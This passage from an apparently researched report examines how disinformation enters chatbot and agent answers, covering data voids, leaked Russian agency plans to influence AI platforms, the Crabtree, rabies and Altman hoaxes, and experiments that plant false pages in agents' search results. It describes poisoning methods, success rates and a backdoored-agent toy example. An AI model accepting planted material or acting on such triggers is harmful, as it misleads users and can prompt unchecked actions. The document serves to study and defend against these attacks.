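In the first kind of answer, Mistral was right because it treated the lack of a report as evidence. If a village had changed hands, a monitor that maps the front line should have mentioned it. The same model could make this inference in one run and miss it in another, so a data void makes a wrong answer more likely but doesn't determine which answer a particular user gets.

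Alyukov and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency more systematically. For every pair of instances of a chatbot, they calculated a score called Hamming loss, which here is just the share of questions on which two runs disagree:

Hamming loss = questions with different verdicts ÷ all questions

On whether an answer supported a false claim, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 3–4% of questions for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok, but 17% for Gemini. The worst pair of Gemini runs disagreed on 5 of the 13 questions (38%). The measure only recorded whether an answer supported the claim, so it would have treated the first three kinds of Volnoye answer as the same. Results for links to Pravda were more stable, and those for Gemini and ChatGPT never varied because neither ever linked to it.

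This variation can also occur without search. Policy Genome asked Qwen3.7 Plus, a Chinese model, why Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election. With web search switched off, the model confirmed the annulment in Russian and denied it in English and Romanian, but only in two of three rounds.

Inconsistency matters more when many agents are involved. Suppose a model accepts a false report in one run out of four, and the runs are independent. A single agent that asks once will probably reject the report. If eight agents ask, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, while the chance that all eight do is 0.25⁸, or less than one in 60,000. So a planted report that works only some of the time could easily set off a few agents, but would be very unlikely to set off all of them together. Real runs are not fully independent, since they may share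 a model and a search index, so the agents would agree more often, whether on the right answer or the wrong one.

### Why 5% and 70% are compatible

The Harvard figure of 5% and the Global Disinformation Index figure of 70% differ partly because they count different things. The Harvard figure covers answers that confirmed a false claim, while the Index's covers answers that repeated one in any form. The Index's closest equivalent to the Harvard figure is the share of all answers that presented the claim as true, which was about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

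Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of questions, although the models and the dates were also different. The overall rate of false answers is a weighted average of two rates:

overall rate = v × (rate in voids) + (1 − v) × (rate on covered topics)

Here v is the share of questions that fall in a void. The Index chose only such questions, so its v is 1. Alyukov and colleagues mixed obscure questions with famous ones, and by April 2025 fact-checkers had already dealt with some of the obscure ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives false answers to 30% of questions in voids and 1% of other questions. An audit that asked only about voids would correctly report a rate of 30%, but a user of the same chatbot who asks about a void once in every hundred questions would get false answers about 1.3% of the time.

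For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, all less than a year old. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to NPR's headline. NewsGuard had already fact-checked these narratives, so the result fits the missing-coverage explanation if those fact-checks or similar articles were online for the chatbots to find. Better models are another likely reason the chatbots did well.

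Nobody outside the AI companies knows what v is for real users. Alyukov and colleagues suggested that the companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would help outsiders estimate it. They are probably right that v is small, and that most people will rarely meet Kremlin disinformation in a chatbot's answers. But this is much less reassuring about someone who plants a story on purpose, because that person can pick a subject where v is 1 for everybody who asks about it.

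### Making a void and then filling it

For some stories, grooming and data voids both explain why chatbots refer to Kremlin disinformation, although the full title of the Harvard audit says that such references reflect "information gaps, not manipulation". Whoever invented the death of the Danish pilot Jepp Hansen created a data void and filled it at the same time. A researcher using the Harvard method to classify the resulting chatbot answers would see a narrow question with no good sources and attribute the answers to missing information.

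Alyukov and colleagues concede that people may create voids artificially and that a campaign could target particular queries. They doubt that the Pravda network does so, because it copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind, whereas a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. This is a fair argument about the network's intentions but a weaker one about its effects, since a network that copies everything will also fill obscure voids, including any that someone else created by making up a story.

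NewsGuard's position is closer to its critics' than the dispute suggests. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, its co-chief executive, Crovitz, blames the lack of other sources. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the March audit, describes grooming as one way of exploiting voids. Sadeghi also reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but kept repeating the same claims from other unreliable sources. We would expect this if the gap in coverage mattered more than which network filled it.

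Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, deliberately created data voids. They invented 56 harmless claims, checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about them, and published a single page on each. One claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 answers.

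Of all the answers, 149 (31%) cited the planted page or used its content. Only 40 of these (26.8%) included any warning. The other 109, about 22% of the total, passed on the planted material without one. This is close to the share of answers in which Claude presented a claim as true in the Index's study, though the definitions differ. Sceptical questions drew more warnings but did not reliably keep the page out of the answer.

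These results are evidence against the idea that flooding is necessary. One page was often enough, as it was for Germain's hot-dog championship, and the Pravda network's millions of articles may be far more than anyone needs to fill a void. Publishing alone was not sufficient, however, since fifteen of the pages were on new sites that search engines had to discover unaided, and none of these appeared in an answer. None of these audits shows that flooding can overcome good coverage. Guerra and colleagues did not compare their voids with well-covered topics. Their closest test was one absurd claim about the heavily reported Epstein files, and it appeared in one of nine answers (11%).

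Claims attached to recent news did best of the five types the researchers tried, with odds of surfacing about 3.6 times the average. This is worrying for anyone who relies on an agent to follow the news, but the experiment did not test a faked emergency. The researchers attached their claims to real events such as exhibitions and conferences, and for safety they rejected any claim that invented an incident there. They also collected their final answers 25 days after publishing the pages, once the results had become reasonably stable from day to day. A false report of a disaster would have to work much faster, before anyone denied it.

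## Project 2026 and the Foundation to Battle Injustice

In the spring of 2026, unknown hackers published files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm that runs influence campaigns for Russia's presidential administration. One file sets monthly targets for "training" AI platforms on doctored encyclopedia articles. No one has produced a similar internal document showing that the operators of the Pravda network, which reposts material in bulk, were aiming at AI systems.

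### The leaked files

Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, reviewed the 73 files for Bloomberg. The files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include proposals, reports on finished campaigns and screenshots of staff chats. Most carry no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers judged them genuine from their content and style. Baker and Bengani also used old domain records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots existed, which would have been hard to fake. Media.am (2026), in *Leaked SDA Files Show Hybrid Operations Against Armenia*, cautioned that the hackers could have mixed forged papers in with real ones, but thought this unlikely.

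A genuine file can still contain false claims. The SDA was reporting to the people who paid for its work, so it had a strong reason to make plans look like achievements. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes chats in which Sofia Zakharova, an official of the presidential administration, oversees funding and receives the project reports. But at least one file describes a real event. It tells how a team left pigs' heads outside mosques in Paris in September 2025, and a Serbian court later convicted three men of doing it.

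A file whose English translation is titled *Projects 2026* contains the plan for AI systems. It lists eight projects, but only two, the "self-populating knowledge bases" for Germany and Armenia, include a target for AI platforms. These were to be copies of Wikipedia with Kremlin-friendly insertions that would outrank the original in search results. Most of the other six, such as video channels for France, are aimed at human audiences.

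Each knowledge base had the same monthly targets: edit 100 articles, make 100 graphics, promote edited articles in search engines 200 times, and "train" six AI platforms on the edited articles 500 times. The file contains no explanation of the last target. An outside firm can't retrain ChatGPT, so "train" presumably means something weaker, such as giving chatbots the articles in conversation. Somebody may also have chosen the word to impress a client.

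*Projects 2026* is still good evidence of intent, because it shows that a Kremlin contractor offered to influence AI answers as a service and counted this among its monthly deliverables. It doesn't show that Tigerweb, the company behind the Pravda network, had the same purpose. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* points out that the Harvard audit, which found little evidence of grooming, came before the leak. The timing matters for judging motive, but the leak doesn't change the audit's results, which were counts of what chatbots answered.

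### What the agency built

The table compares the agency's account of four of its projects with what journalists could find.

| Project | The agency's account | What journalists found |
|---|---|---|
| German knowledge base | Servers launched, over 200,000 pages in the database | No identified website |
| Armenian knowledge base | Servers launched, over 50,000 pages in the database | Three sites with pages copied from Wikipedia, offline since 9 June 2026 |
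| Think tank | English site launched, three more languages to follow | A site called the World Center for Strategic Studies, with unsigned articles |
| Yerevan One, a news site for Armenians in Russia | Licensed site launched | A working site that regularly criticises Armenia's government |

Reports differ on whether the pages for the German project already existed. Baker and Bengani wrote that, according to the plan, 200,000 had already been created. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, which summarises a report by the German news site t-online, said the project was "set to encompass" that many. According to the translated file, the database already held over 200,000 pages, but the agency was still assembling the content. So the SDA claimed to have a large store of pages, but not a finished encyclopedia that Germans or chatbots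 could visit.

No outsider has confirmed even that much. The file lists no websites, and The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, thought the figure might be exaggerated. Even if the figure is accurate, it may mean little, because anyone can copy Wikipedia's articles in bulk. Editing them by hand would have been much slower. At 100 articles a month, the agency would have altered 1,200 in a year, or 0.6% of the German pages. Nearly everything on such a site would be ordinary Wikipedia text, so a search engine or a model might treat it as trustworthy. But most of the site would then be an exact duplicate of Wikipedia, and developers try to remove duplicates before training.

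The dates of the think tank's website are another reason to read the progress reports sceptically. Baker and Bengani date the German plan to 15 January, and *Projects 2026* lists the same targets, which suggests it was written around the same time. *Projects 2026* describes the think tank's English site as launched, but according to Laine and colleagues, the domain in the leaked screenshot dates only from 30 March. The agency may have used an earlier address or updated the file later. If not, it reported the site as launched about ten weeks before the site had a domain name.

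The site does show how such a source could mislead a chatbot. One of its main articles summarises a paper that a researcher presented at the French Institute of International Relations. The summary concludes that Europe faces a political and economic crisis, but Baker and Bengani found no such conclusion in the paper. If a model retrieved the summary, a respectable institute would appear to support a claim it never made.

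Journalists inflated some of the numbers as well. JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia* reported the 50,000 Armenian pages as a goal of 50,000 clone websites, and Media.am reported them as 50,000 edited pages. At the agency's target of 100 edits a month, editing 50,000 pages would take over 41 years.

### A site in place before the vote

Armenia held a parliamentary election on 7 June 2026. The prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had been moving the country away from Russia and towards Europe and the United States. Media.am found that the election was the SDA's main focus in the leaked files. Among the agency's plans for Yerevan One, "Russian Armenians Decide" argues that Armenians with Russian citizenship could swing the result, and proposes to turn them against Pashinyan.

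The proposal for the Armenian Wikipedia clone carries the date 14 April in its metadata, 54 days before the vote. Editors would find the most-read pages and add links and blocks of text to them. Media.am gives the articles on Yerevan and the judicial system as examples. One page would describe invented crimes by a leading politician. The proposal called for hosting the site in Turkey so that anyone who traced it would suspect Turks instead of Russians.

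Baker and Bengani found three sites that fit this description. All three were registered in January and shared a server address. They carried pages about Armenia copied from the Russian-language Wikipedia, and a page on the Armenian diaspora left out references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. A Delaware company with an office in Turkey hosted one of the sites. Websites belonging to SNG-Media, a group that works with the SDA according to a leaked brochure, credited pictures to that same site even though the pictures were available elsewhere. Together, these details make it likely, but do not prove, that the SDA ran the three sites.

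The hosting company suspended the sites on 9 June, two days after the election, and hasn't explained why. If the sites were meant to influence voters, the suspension came too late to matter.

This is the clearest documented case of someone intending to have false material in place for search engines and chatbots by a known date. The intention is partly inferred, because the explicit election plan concerns Yerevan One, and only the timing and the surrounding files tie the clone to the vote. The sites went up more than four months before the vote, which gave search engines plenty of time to index them. That was too little time for the material to be of much use as training data, so the plan could only have worked through retrieval, despite the agency's talk of "training".

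Elections suit this kind of preparation because the date is public long in advance. The operator can publish the pages early and doesn't need to make anything happen on the day. Voters will become more interested in the candidates as it approaches, and chatbots will search for information about them when people ask. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, told Bloomberg that copies of the encyclopedia rarely last because their owners can't keep them up to date. That is a smaller problem for a site that only has to survive until polling day than for a permanent rival to Wikipedia.

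Russian operators had prepared websites for elections before. Gnida Project's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* counts 100 fake media sites for Germany's 2025 election and at least 175 for Moldova's. It attributes both sets to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads invented scandals. Unlike the earlier sites, the pages planned for Armenia were also meant for chatbots to use.

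The traffic forecast didn't fit the electoral calendar very well. According to The Insider, the SDA promised about 5,000 visits a day in the first three months and 30% growth in every month after that. Three months from the date of the proposal would have ended in mid-July, five weeks after the vote. The promised growth is also hard to believe:

5,000 × 1.3¹² ≈ 116,000 visits a day after another year

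Armenia has about three million people. The audience would also have included Armenians abroad, but this looks like a number from a sales pitch.

### Views, votes and chatbot answers

The results that journalists have described from the leaked files are press coverage of stunts, such as the pigs' heads, and view counts for false stories on social media. None of them concern chatbots. One story, from June 2025, claimed that Pashinyan had bought a villa in Marseille. According to the internal report, it got 10.6 million views, including 2 million for posts by 17 "project contractors". Another, about flats in Dubai that Volodymyr Zelensky had supposedly bought for his mother, reportedly got 86 million views, including 10 million for posts by 19 contractors. The campaign's own posts therefore accounted for between a tenth and a fifth of the reported views. Gnida Project believes that the Storm-1516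 team wrote these reports on its own campaigns.

Pashinyan had to deny the Marseille story in public, but he still won the election decisively a year later. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 campaigns against Armenia that it attributes to Storm-1516, so the villa story was one of many. Pashinyan might have won by more without them, and the election result can't show what answers chatbots were giving. No published test shows whether any chatbot used the three Armenian sites before they went offline.

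### The Demos study

Researchers have tested chatbots on another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. It presents itself as a human rights group that investigates censorship and persecution. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have imposed sanctions on it.

*GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), a report from the British think tank Demos, examined whether the Foundation's stories turn up in AI answers. Nilsson-Julien describes the test in the Euronews article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the Foundation's articles and wrote questions about them in English, German and French. They put the questions to five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral, and collected 3,000 answers. If they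 spread these evenly, each model answered four times per narrative in each language.

| What the answer did | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the Foundation's material as a legitimate part of the debate, repeated it uncritically or endorsed it | 16.6% | 498 |
| Discussed the subject without disclosing that the source was under sanctions | 30.9% | 927 |
| Rejected or debunked the claim in some way | 52% | 1,560 |

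One of the stories was that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products. When asked about it, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited an article by the Foundation as supporting evidence. Mistral Small 3.2 endorsed the story that Ukraine's power shortages were partly due to cryptocurrency mining by Zelensky's circle, and cited a months-long investigation that the Foundation said it had carried out.

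The 16.6% figure is more worrying, although it includes both answers that endorsed the claim and answers that made the milder mistake of presenting it as one side of a debate. The 30.9% figure is harder to interpret. Those answers left out important information, but an answer can omit a source's origin without stating anything false.

The answers contained 437 different links to the Foundation's material across many sites. Miller calls this "synthetic laundering", which means making one source look like many. A model that counts pages without checking their origin could mistake the copies for wide agreement.

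### Did the Foundation aim at AI?

Miller and colleagues went further and argued that the Foundation had deliberately configured its pages for AI systems. They found that 98% of the pages they audited placed no limit on how much text AI crawlers could extract. The security blog flyingpenguin showed in *Haversack of RAG* that this is poor evidence of intent, because a common plugin for WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, applies this setting by default. The same setting was on Demos's own page announcing the report and on the Euronews article about it.

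Flyingpenguin also objects that the researchers asked leading questions about made-up stories, so a chatbot that accepted the premise would show only that it was suggestible. This objection is fair, and it limits what the study proves. Few people ask whether Ukraine is eating its dead, and the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet the Foundation's claims. It also can't show why the Foundation wrote its articles. The SDA files document an intention to influence AI, but they belong to a different organisation.

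The study also did not distinguish between stories the models found on the live web and stories they had learned in training. The 437 links make live retrieval more likely, because models often get web addresses wrong when they reproduce them from training data. Still, the researchers could have checked by asking the same questions with web search switched off.

NewsGuard had also reported 16.6% in a 2025 test on Australian election falsehoods, and the blog Flyingpenguin takes the match as a hint that the method produces the number. This argument is less convincing, because two matching percentages from different models and topics are weak evidence for it.

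The blog's complaint that such reports advertise the propagandists' work has better support, some of it from the SDA leak. In its report on the pigs' heads, the agency boasts of the news coverage and lists many articles about the attack at the end. A contractor could now cite a British think tank to convince a client that chatbots are repeating Russian stories.

OpenAI told Euronews that it had since retired GPT-4.1 Mini, and that the model had been available only to developers through its programming interface, not in the public ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished the raw model in the study from its product Vibe Work, a ready-made agent with built-in reasoning and context scanning. Google and xAI did not respond before publication.

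These replies are reasonable for public chatbots, and the study probably overstates the risk to someone using a current one. They are less reassuring about agents, because developers build many of them on models they access through an API, often small, cheap ones like GPT-4.1 Mini. The Global Disinformation Index found that newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, aren't immune either.

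## Three false breaking stories: Bondi Beach, the rabies hoax and the Altman edit

Whoever built the Armenian copies of Wikipedia had months to prepare for a known election date, but breaking news allows much less time. Between December 2025 and August 2026, false reports about supposedly recent events appeared in answers from the chatbot Grok, the search engine DuckDuckGo and Google Search, by a different route each time. Dates and some clock times survive for all three incidents, and they roughly indicate how quickly a false report can enter an automated answer and how long it can stay there.

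### Bondi Beach

At 6:40 pm on 14 December 2025, a father and son opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed Al Ahmed, tackled one of the gunmen and took his gun, and video of the struggle spread quickly. Within hours, a website called The Daily had credited a nonexistent man, "Edward Crabtree", with disarming the gunman.

In *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, Atkinson (2025) fact-checked the article for AAP, an Australian news agency. Crabtree was supposedly a 43-year-old IT professional who had given The Daily an exclusive interview from a hospital bed, where the prime minister had visited him. Some of the inventions were easy to check. The article put the attack at 2:47 pm on Saturday, almost 28 hours too early. It also described Crabtree pinning the gunman to the ground, but the video shows the gunman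 walking away while Ahmed points the gun at him.

The site's domain was registered only hours after the attack, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025), and nothing on the site was more than 24 hours old. The only other working article was about climate policy. A privacy service in Iceland hides the owner's details, so it's unclear who set up the site or why.

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Information Age, the news site of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed how Grok first got the hero's name wrong. Two users were offended by a popular post that treated Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam. One of them asked Grok for the hero's "real name", and it correctly answered Ahmed. The other then gave Grok the contents of The Daily's article, and Grok changed its answer to Crabtree. Its reply also said four people had died and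 11 were injured, figures presumably taken from the same article.

This happened early on Monday morning. If "early" means before six o'clock, that was at most about 11 hours after the attack, and the website was created within those hours.

The first known error therefore came from an article that a user put directly into the conversation, so it didn't have to be crawled, indexed or ranked by a search engine. There was no data void either, since Grok had given the right name moments before. It gave more weight to the text in the conversation than to its own earlier answer. Anyone who can post in a thread that an agent reads could try the same thing, but reaching many agents would be slow because they would have to post in each thread separately.

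The later errors are harder to trace. Information Age saw several other accounts feeding Grok false material, with mixed success. But Grok also told a confused user that the hero was Crabtree, contradicting a post that celebrated Ahmed, and it mentioned Crabtree to someone asking about making a children's book. There is no sign that either user had pasted in the article. Grok may have retrieved the website or read posts on X, possibly including its own earlier replies.

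Posts on X seem the more likely source. One of them, with more than 80,000 views, described Crabtree as a father of two who owned a fruit shop. Those details came from press reports about Ahmed, whereas The Daily's article said Crabtree worked in IT. The false name was already circulating without the article that introduced it, so a model could have picked it up without visiting the website.

So there is good evidence that a user pasted the story in, but none that Grok had already found the page by itself. When Information Age later asked who had tackled the gunman, Grok named Ahmed and traced the Crabtree story to The Daily. By then it had read something about the site, possibly one of the fact-checks that AAP and DW published on 15 December.

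Grok's answers gradually improved as users repeatedly corrected it, but it still named Crabtree now and then, so the case has no single correction time. When Information Age asked xAI for an explanation, it received what looked like an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Grok also made mistakes unrelated to The Daily, such as misidentifying Ahmed as an Israeli hostage of Hamas, so some users would have received wrong answers that day even if nobody had planted anything.

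### The rabies hoax

Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum, post absurd claims, such as that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup, in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* dates the group to January 2026 and puts its membership at 45,000. The group's favourite story was that JD Vance, the US vice-president, had died of rabies. *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes the mourning posts, forged screenshots and comments from people pretending to discuss a real tragedy.

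The joke then appeared as a news report on WKNA49, a website that looks like a local broadcaster's. The article, dated 7 June 2026, claimed that Donald Trump had also died, and that Vance had bitten him on the advice of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who thought the bite would confer "superpowers".

The group may not have planned this article. According to Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026), the site appears to run largely on AI and took its story from the group. If that is right, one automated system turned a forum joke into a news article and another cited it as evidence. People can make the same mistake, as Tom's Guide did when it described WKNA49 as "an official news channel" in an article that criticised AI tools for failing to verify their sources.

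On 25 June, the technology site Futurism reported that DuckDuckGo was telling its users that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The answer came from Search Assist, a feature that scans the web and writes a short answer to a search. DuckDuckGo says on its help pages that these answers always link to one or two sources. This one linked to the WKNA49 article and a genuine ABC News report about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies.

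The ABC report didn't mention Trump. Search Assist probably retrieved it because it was about a death from rabies, but citing it put a major news organisation's name under a false answer. The other source had copied a joke, so the answer had no independent support, even though a user who counted the links would have seen two sources for the president's death.

Trump's supposed death from rabies was a data void, even though he is one of the most heavily reported people in the world. The search in Futurism's screenshot was "when did trump die of rabies", and there was nothing reliable to find on that subject because no reporter had a reason to write that he did not have rabies. More than two weeks of ordinary news about a living president contradicted the story, but those reports had nothing to do with rabies, so the search was unlikely to return them. The question also assumed that he was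 dead, which made it much like the leading prompts in NewsGuard's audit. A neutral question about Trump's health might well have produced a correct answer.

Other AI systems seem to have resisted the hoax. Futurism described mock complaints in the forum about models that kept answering that Vance was alive and that the story was satire. Besides DuckDuckGo, the only product known to have failed is the AI search of the browser company Brave, which repeated the claim about Vance. According to Antipov, Brave responded that no search engine, with or without AI, is an oracle of truth, and that users should check the sources themselves. That advice is reasonable for a person reading one answer but less useful when an agent runs hundreds of searches unattended.

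DuckDuckGo took more responsibility. It said that people had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and that it had fixed the result and was planning updates, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*. The fix removes only one false answer, so stopping the next hoax depends on the updates.

If the date on the WKNA49 article is right, the press noticed Search Assist's answer 18 days after the article was published, but Search Assist could have begun giving that answer at any time in between. Antipov reported the correction on the morning of 27 June, less than two days after the first news stories.

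The quick repair suggests that the story came through retrieval, as in the hot-dog test. Ferdinand (2026), in *When the Internet Lies to AI*, notes that there is no evidence that any model learned the story in training. DuckDuckGo also doesn't train the models it uses. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, lists Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI as the sources of the models behind its AI products.

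### The Altman edit

On 12 August 2026, someone edited the English Wikipedia article on Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to say that he had been murdered. *The correction runs on a different clock*, a post on onyxdigital's personal blog, gives times for the Wikipedia edits, taken from published reconstructions of the article's history. The last row of the table comes from Android Authority's *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (2026).

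| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 09:47 | Someone rewrites the article to say that an assassin killed Altman in Seattle that morning, and adds a date of death |
| 10:29 | A volunteer editor reverses the change |
| 12:39 | Someone puts the date of death back, and editors remove it within minutes |
| 20:19 | Android Authority reports that Google no longer shows the date of death |

The false text was live for about 42 minutes. Kolbe, Bri and colleagues give the same figure in *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life*, an article in the Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. The Wikimedia Foundation said that editors had reversed the false edits to the article within one to 43 minutes. It also said that volunteers deal with most vandalism within ten minutes, so the original edit lasted longer than usual.

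Google's knowledge panel, the box in search results that shows a well-known person's photograph, job title and a few dates, had already copied the claim. People who searched for Altman saw a false report that he had died on 12 August. Google replied on X that this was "not a manual change by Google" and that vandalism of public sources can affect what Search shows.

Google's software fills this panel automatically from a database of facts, which it builds from sources such as Wikipedia. The panel is not a language model, and nothing in the process judges whether an article is plausible. The incident is good evidence that automated copying can be very fast, but it is no evidence of how easily a chatbot accepts a false report. onyxdigital found no language model that had repeated the false report of the death.

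Nobody outside Google knows how long the panel was wrong, because Google has no public record of panel changes like Wikipedia's, which logs every edit to the minute. According to onyxdigital, the press reported that the panel took longer to recover than Wikipedia did. Going by the times in the table, the panel can't have shown the death before 09:47, and the date was gone by the time Android Authority published. The error therefore lasted at most 10 hours and 32 minutes, and possibly far less.

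Wikipedia's defences worked reasonably well. Its software flagged the edit as a possible unsourced addition to the biography of a living person. Volunteers then made or reversed 22 edits in a day, compared with five in the whole previous month, and restricted the page to established accounts. But none of this reached the copy in Google's database.

Sites that copied Wikipedia had the same weakness long before AI search. In 2005 a false biography linked the American journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations. After Wikipedia corrected it, the false version stayed on Answers.com and Reference.com for another three weeks. In 2007 a false report that the comedian Sinbad had died was on Wikipedia for about 72 minutes and still became international news.

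The panel gave Altman a date of death while the same record still listed him as chief executive of OpenAI, which was a clue that something was wrong. No major news organisation had reported the death either, but software that only copies a date from one place to another does not check for news reports.

Reports soon followed that vandals had edited Wikipedia the next day to say another AI executive had died. The blogger behind onyxdigital included this in an early draft, then read six months of the article's edits and found no such change. The story seems to have come from one outlet that had put both names in a headline. Wikipedia's public edit history was enough to disprove the claim, but there was no comparable record for checking what Google's panel had shown.

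### Comparing the cases

| | Bondi Beach | Rabies hoax | Altman edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was false | One detail of a real attack | The whole event | The whole event |
| Where it appeared | Grok, a chatbot | Search Assist, and in part Brave's AI search | Google's knowledge panel, which is not a language model |
| Route | A user pasted in the article; later route unknown | Retrieval at the time of the question | Automatic copying from Wikipedia |
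| Time from publication to uptake | Less than half a day | At most 18 days, going by the article's date | Probably under 42 minutes |
| How long the error lasted | Faded gradually, with relapses | Unknown, but fixed within two days of the first press reports | Unknown, but at most about 10.5 hours |

The difference between a false detail and a false event matters for a backdoor that waits for an event. In the toy example of the calendar agent and the town hall clock, a story like The Daily's would be like a report that the clock has stopped which gets the clockmaker's name wrong. The clock really has stopped, so the agent's hidden rule takes effect whether or not the name is right. To activate the rule while the clock is still running, someone would have to falsely report that it had stopped, just as the rabies and Altman stories each reported a death that hadn't happened.

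A false detail about a real event has to compete with existing news coverage, while an invented event at first does not. Ahmed's real name was in the news before Grok made its error. Neither Search Assist nor Google's panel treated the lack of coverage of an invented event as a warning sign.

All three false stories took little money or effort to produce. The Crabtree story needed a web domain and one article, the rabies hoax needed volunteers with spare time, and the Altman story needed a single edit. The rabies and Altman cases show that a wholly invented event can get into automated answers this easily, as Germain's hot-dog contest had already suggested for a subject of little public interest.

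These three cases are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because failures rarely make the news. Members of r/poisonai had been posting false claims for about five months before the press noticed the rabies answer, and most of those claims seem to have had no effect. Vandals edit Wikipedia every day, and very few of their edits appear on a Google panel. For someone planning a hoax, the effort each attempt takes may matter less than the number of attempts needed for one to succeed.

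The route a false report takes affects who sees it. Search Assist was answering a question about Trump's death from rabies, which hardly anyone would ask without having already heard the story. Grok's first error appeared in a single thread. Google's panel, by contrast, could show the false report of Altman's death to anyone who looked him up for any reason. An agent preparing notes for a meeting with OpenAI could have come across it without asking whether Altman was alive.

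How long a report stays up affects how many agents see it. Suppose that an agent looks Altman up once a day at a random time. Its chance of opening the Wikipedia article during the false period would be

42 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day ≈ 3%

If it relied on Google's panel instead, and the panel was wrong for the full 10 hours and 32 minutes, the chance would be

632 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 44%

The second figure is an upper limit, since the panel may have been corrected much sooner. But an uncorrected copy can reach more agents than the original, and those agents would see it at different times of day. Nearly all agents that check every few minutes would see even the 42-minute edit.

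None of the people involved could control the timing precisely. Whoever wrote the Crabtree article had to wait for a real attack. The Reddit group could publish whenever it liked, but it could not control when WKNA49 would copy the story or when Search Assist would start using it. The Altman vandal had the most control, choosing the minute of the edit, but Google's software still had to collect the page before a volunteer repaired it. If the volunteer had repaired it within the usual ten minutes, the panel might never have changed.

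The public accounts of the three incidents also include no case of an agent acting on the false reports. Grok, Search Assist and the panel only displayed text, which a reader could dismiss. An agent with access to email or a brokerage account might have acted on a report before anyone corrected it. Such a case might also be hard to spot, because the false report could be gone by the time anyone investigated the agent's actions.

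onyxdigital proposes that any system which copies from an editable source should publish how long its corrections take. This would help developers decide how long an agent should wait before acting on news. Outsiders can currently check only one duration from the three cases, Wikipedia's 42 minutes.

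## Experiments that plant false pages among search results

Nobody outside the companies could see what Grok or Search Assist had read before giving a false answer, or check how they would have answered without that material. Researchers can do both in a laboratory by asking an agent a question, adding a false page to its search results, and comparing the answer with one from a run without that page. The false page never goes onto the public web.

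In these experiments an agent almost never produces the chosen falsehood by itself, so the result depends on two things:

chance of a false answer = chance that the page reaches the agent × chance that the agent accepts the page once it has read it

Many of the experiments insert the page directly, which pushes the first chance close to 100%. They are therefore good evidence about the second chance but poor evidence about the first.

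### One false page

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *SAFESEARCH*, most of it in September 2025. They used 300 questions, 17 models and three agent designs. In the simplest design, the model received the results of a single search, and in the second it could search up to three times. The third was a deep research agent, which splits a question into several searches, considers whether it needs more, and then writes a report. The researchers added one false page after the five genuine results of the first search and did not alter the results of any later searches.

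The share of unsafe answers ranged from 90.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini in the simplest design to 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to three searches. These answers included hidden advertising, harmful advice and false claims. False claims were the most effective type, and GPT-4.1 Mini repeated them in 96.7% of cases.

The baseline was close to zero because the researchers discarded any question that produced the bad answer without the false page. They also discarded questions where the page failed to mislead Qwen3-8B, a small model. The rates therefore apply to pages that had already misled at least one model, which makes them higher than they would be for an average false page. Dong and colleagues warn against reading the rates as an estimate of how often deployed agents fail.

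Longer research doesn't remove the problem. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave 100 research tasks to two open-source deep research programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. For every task they invented a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. Some documents, for example, falsely claimed that a chemistry program had a new feature for modelling electric fields. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. None of the reports did so without the documents, but 54.7% did when one document was available.

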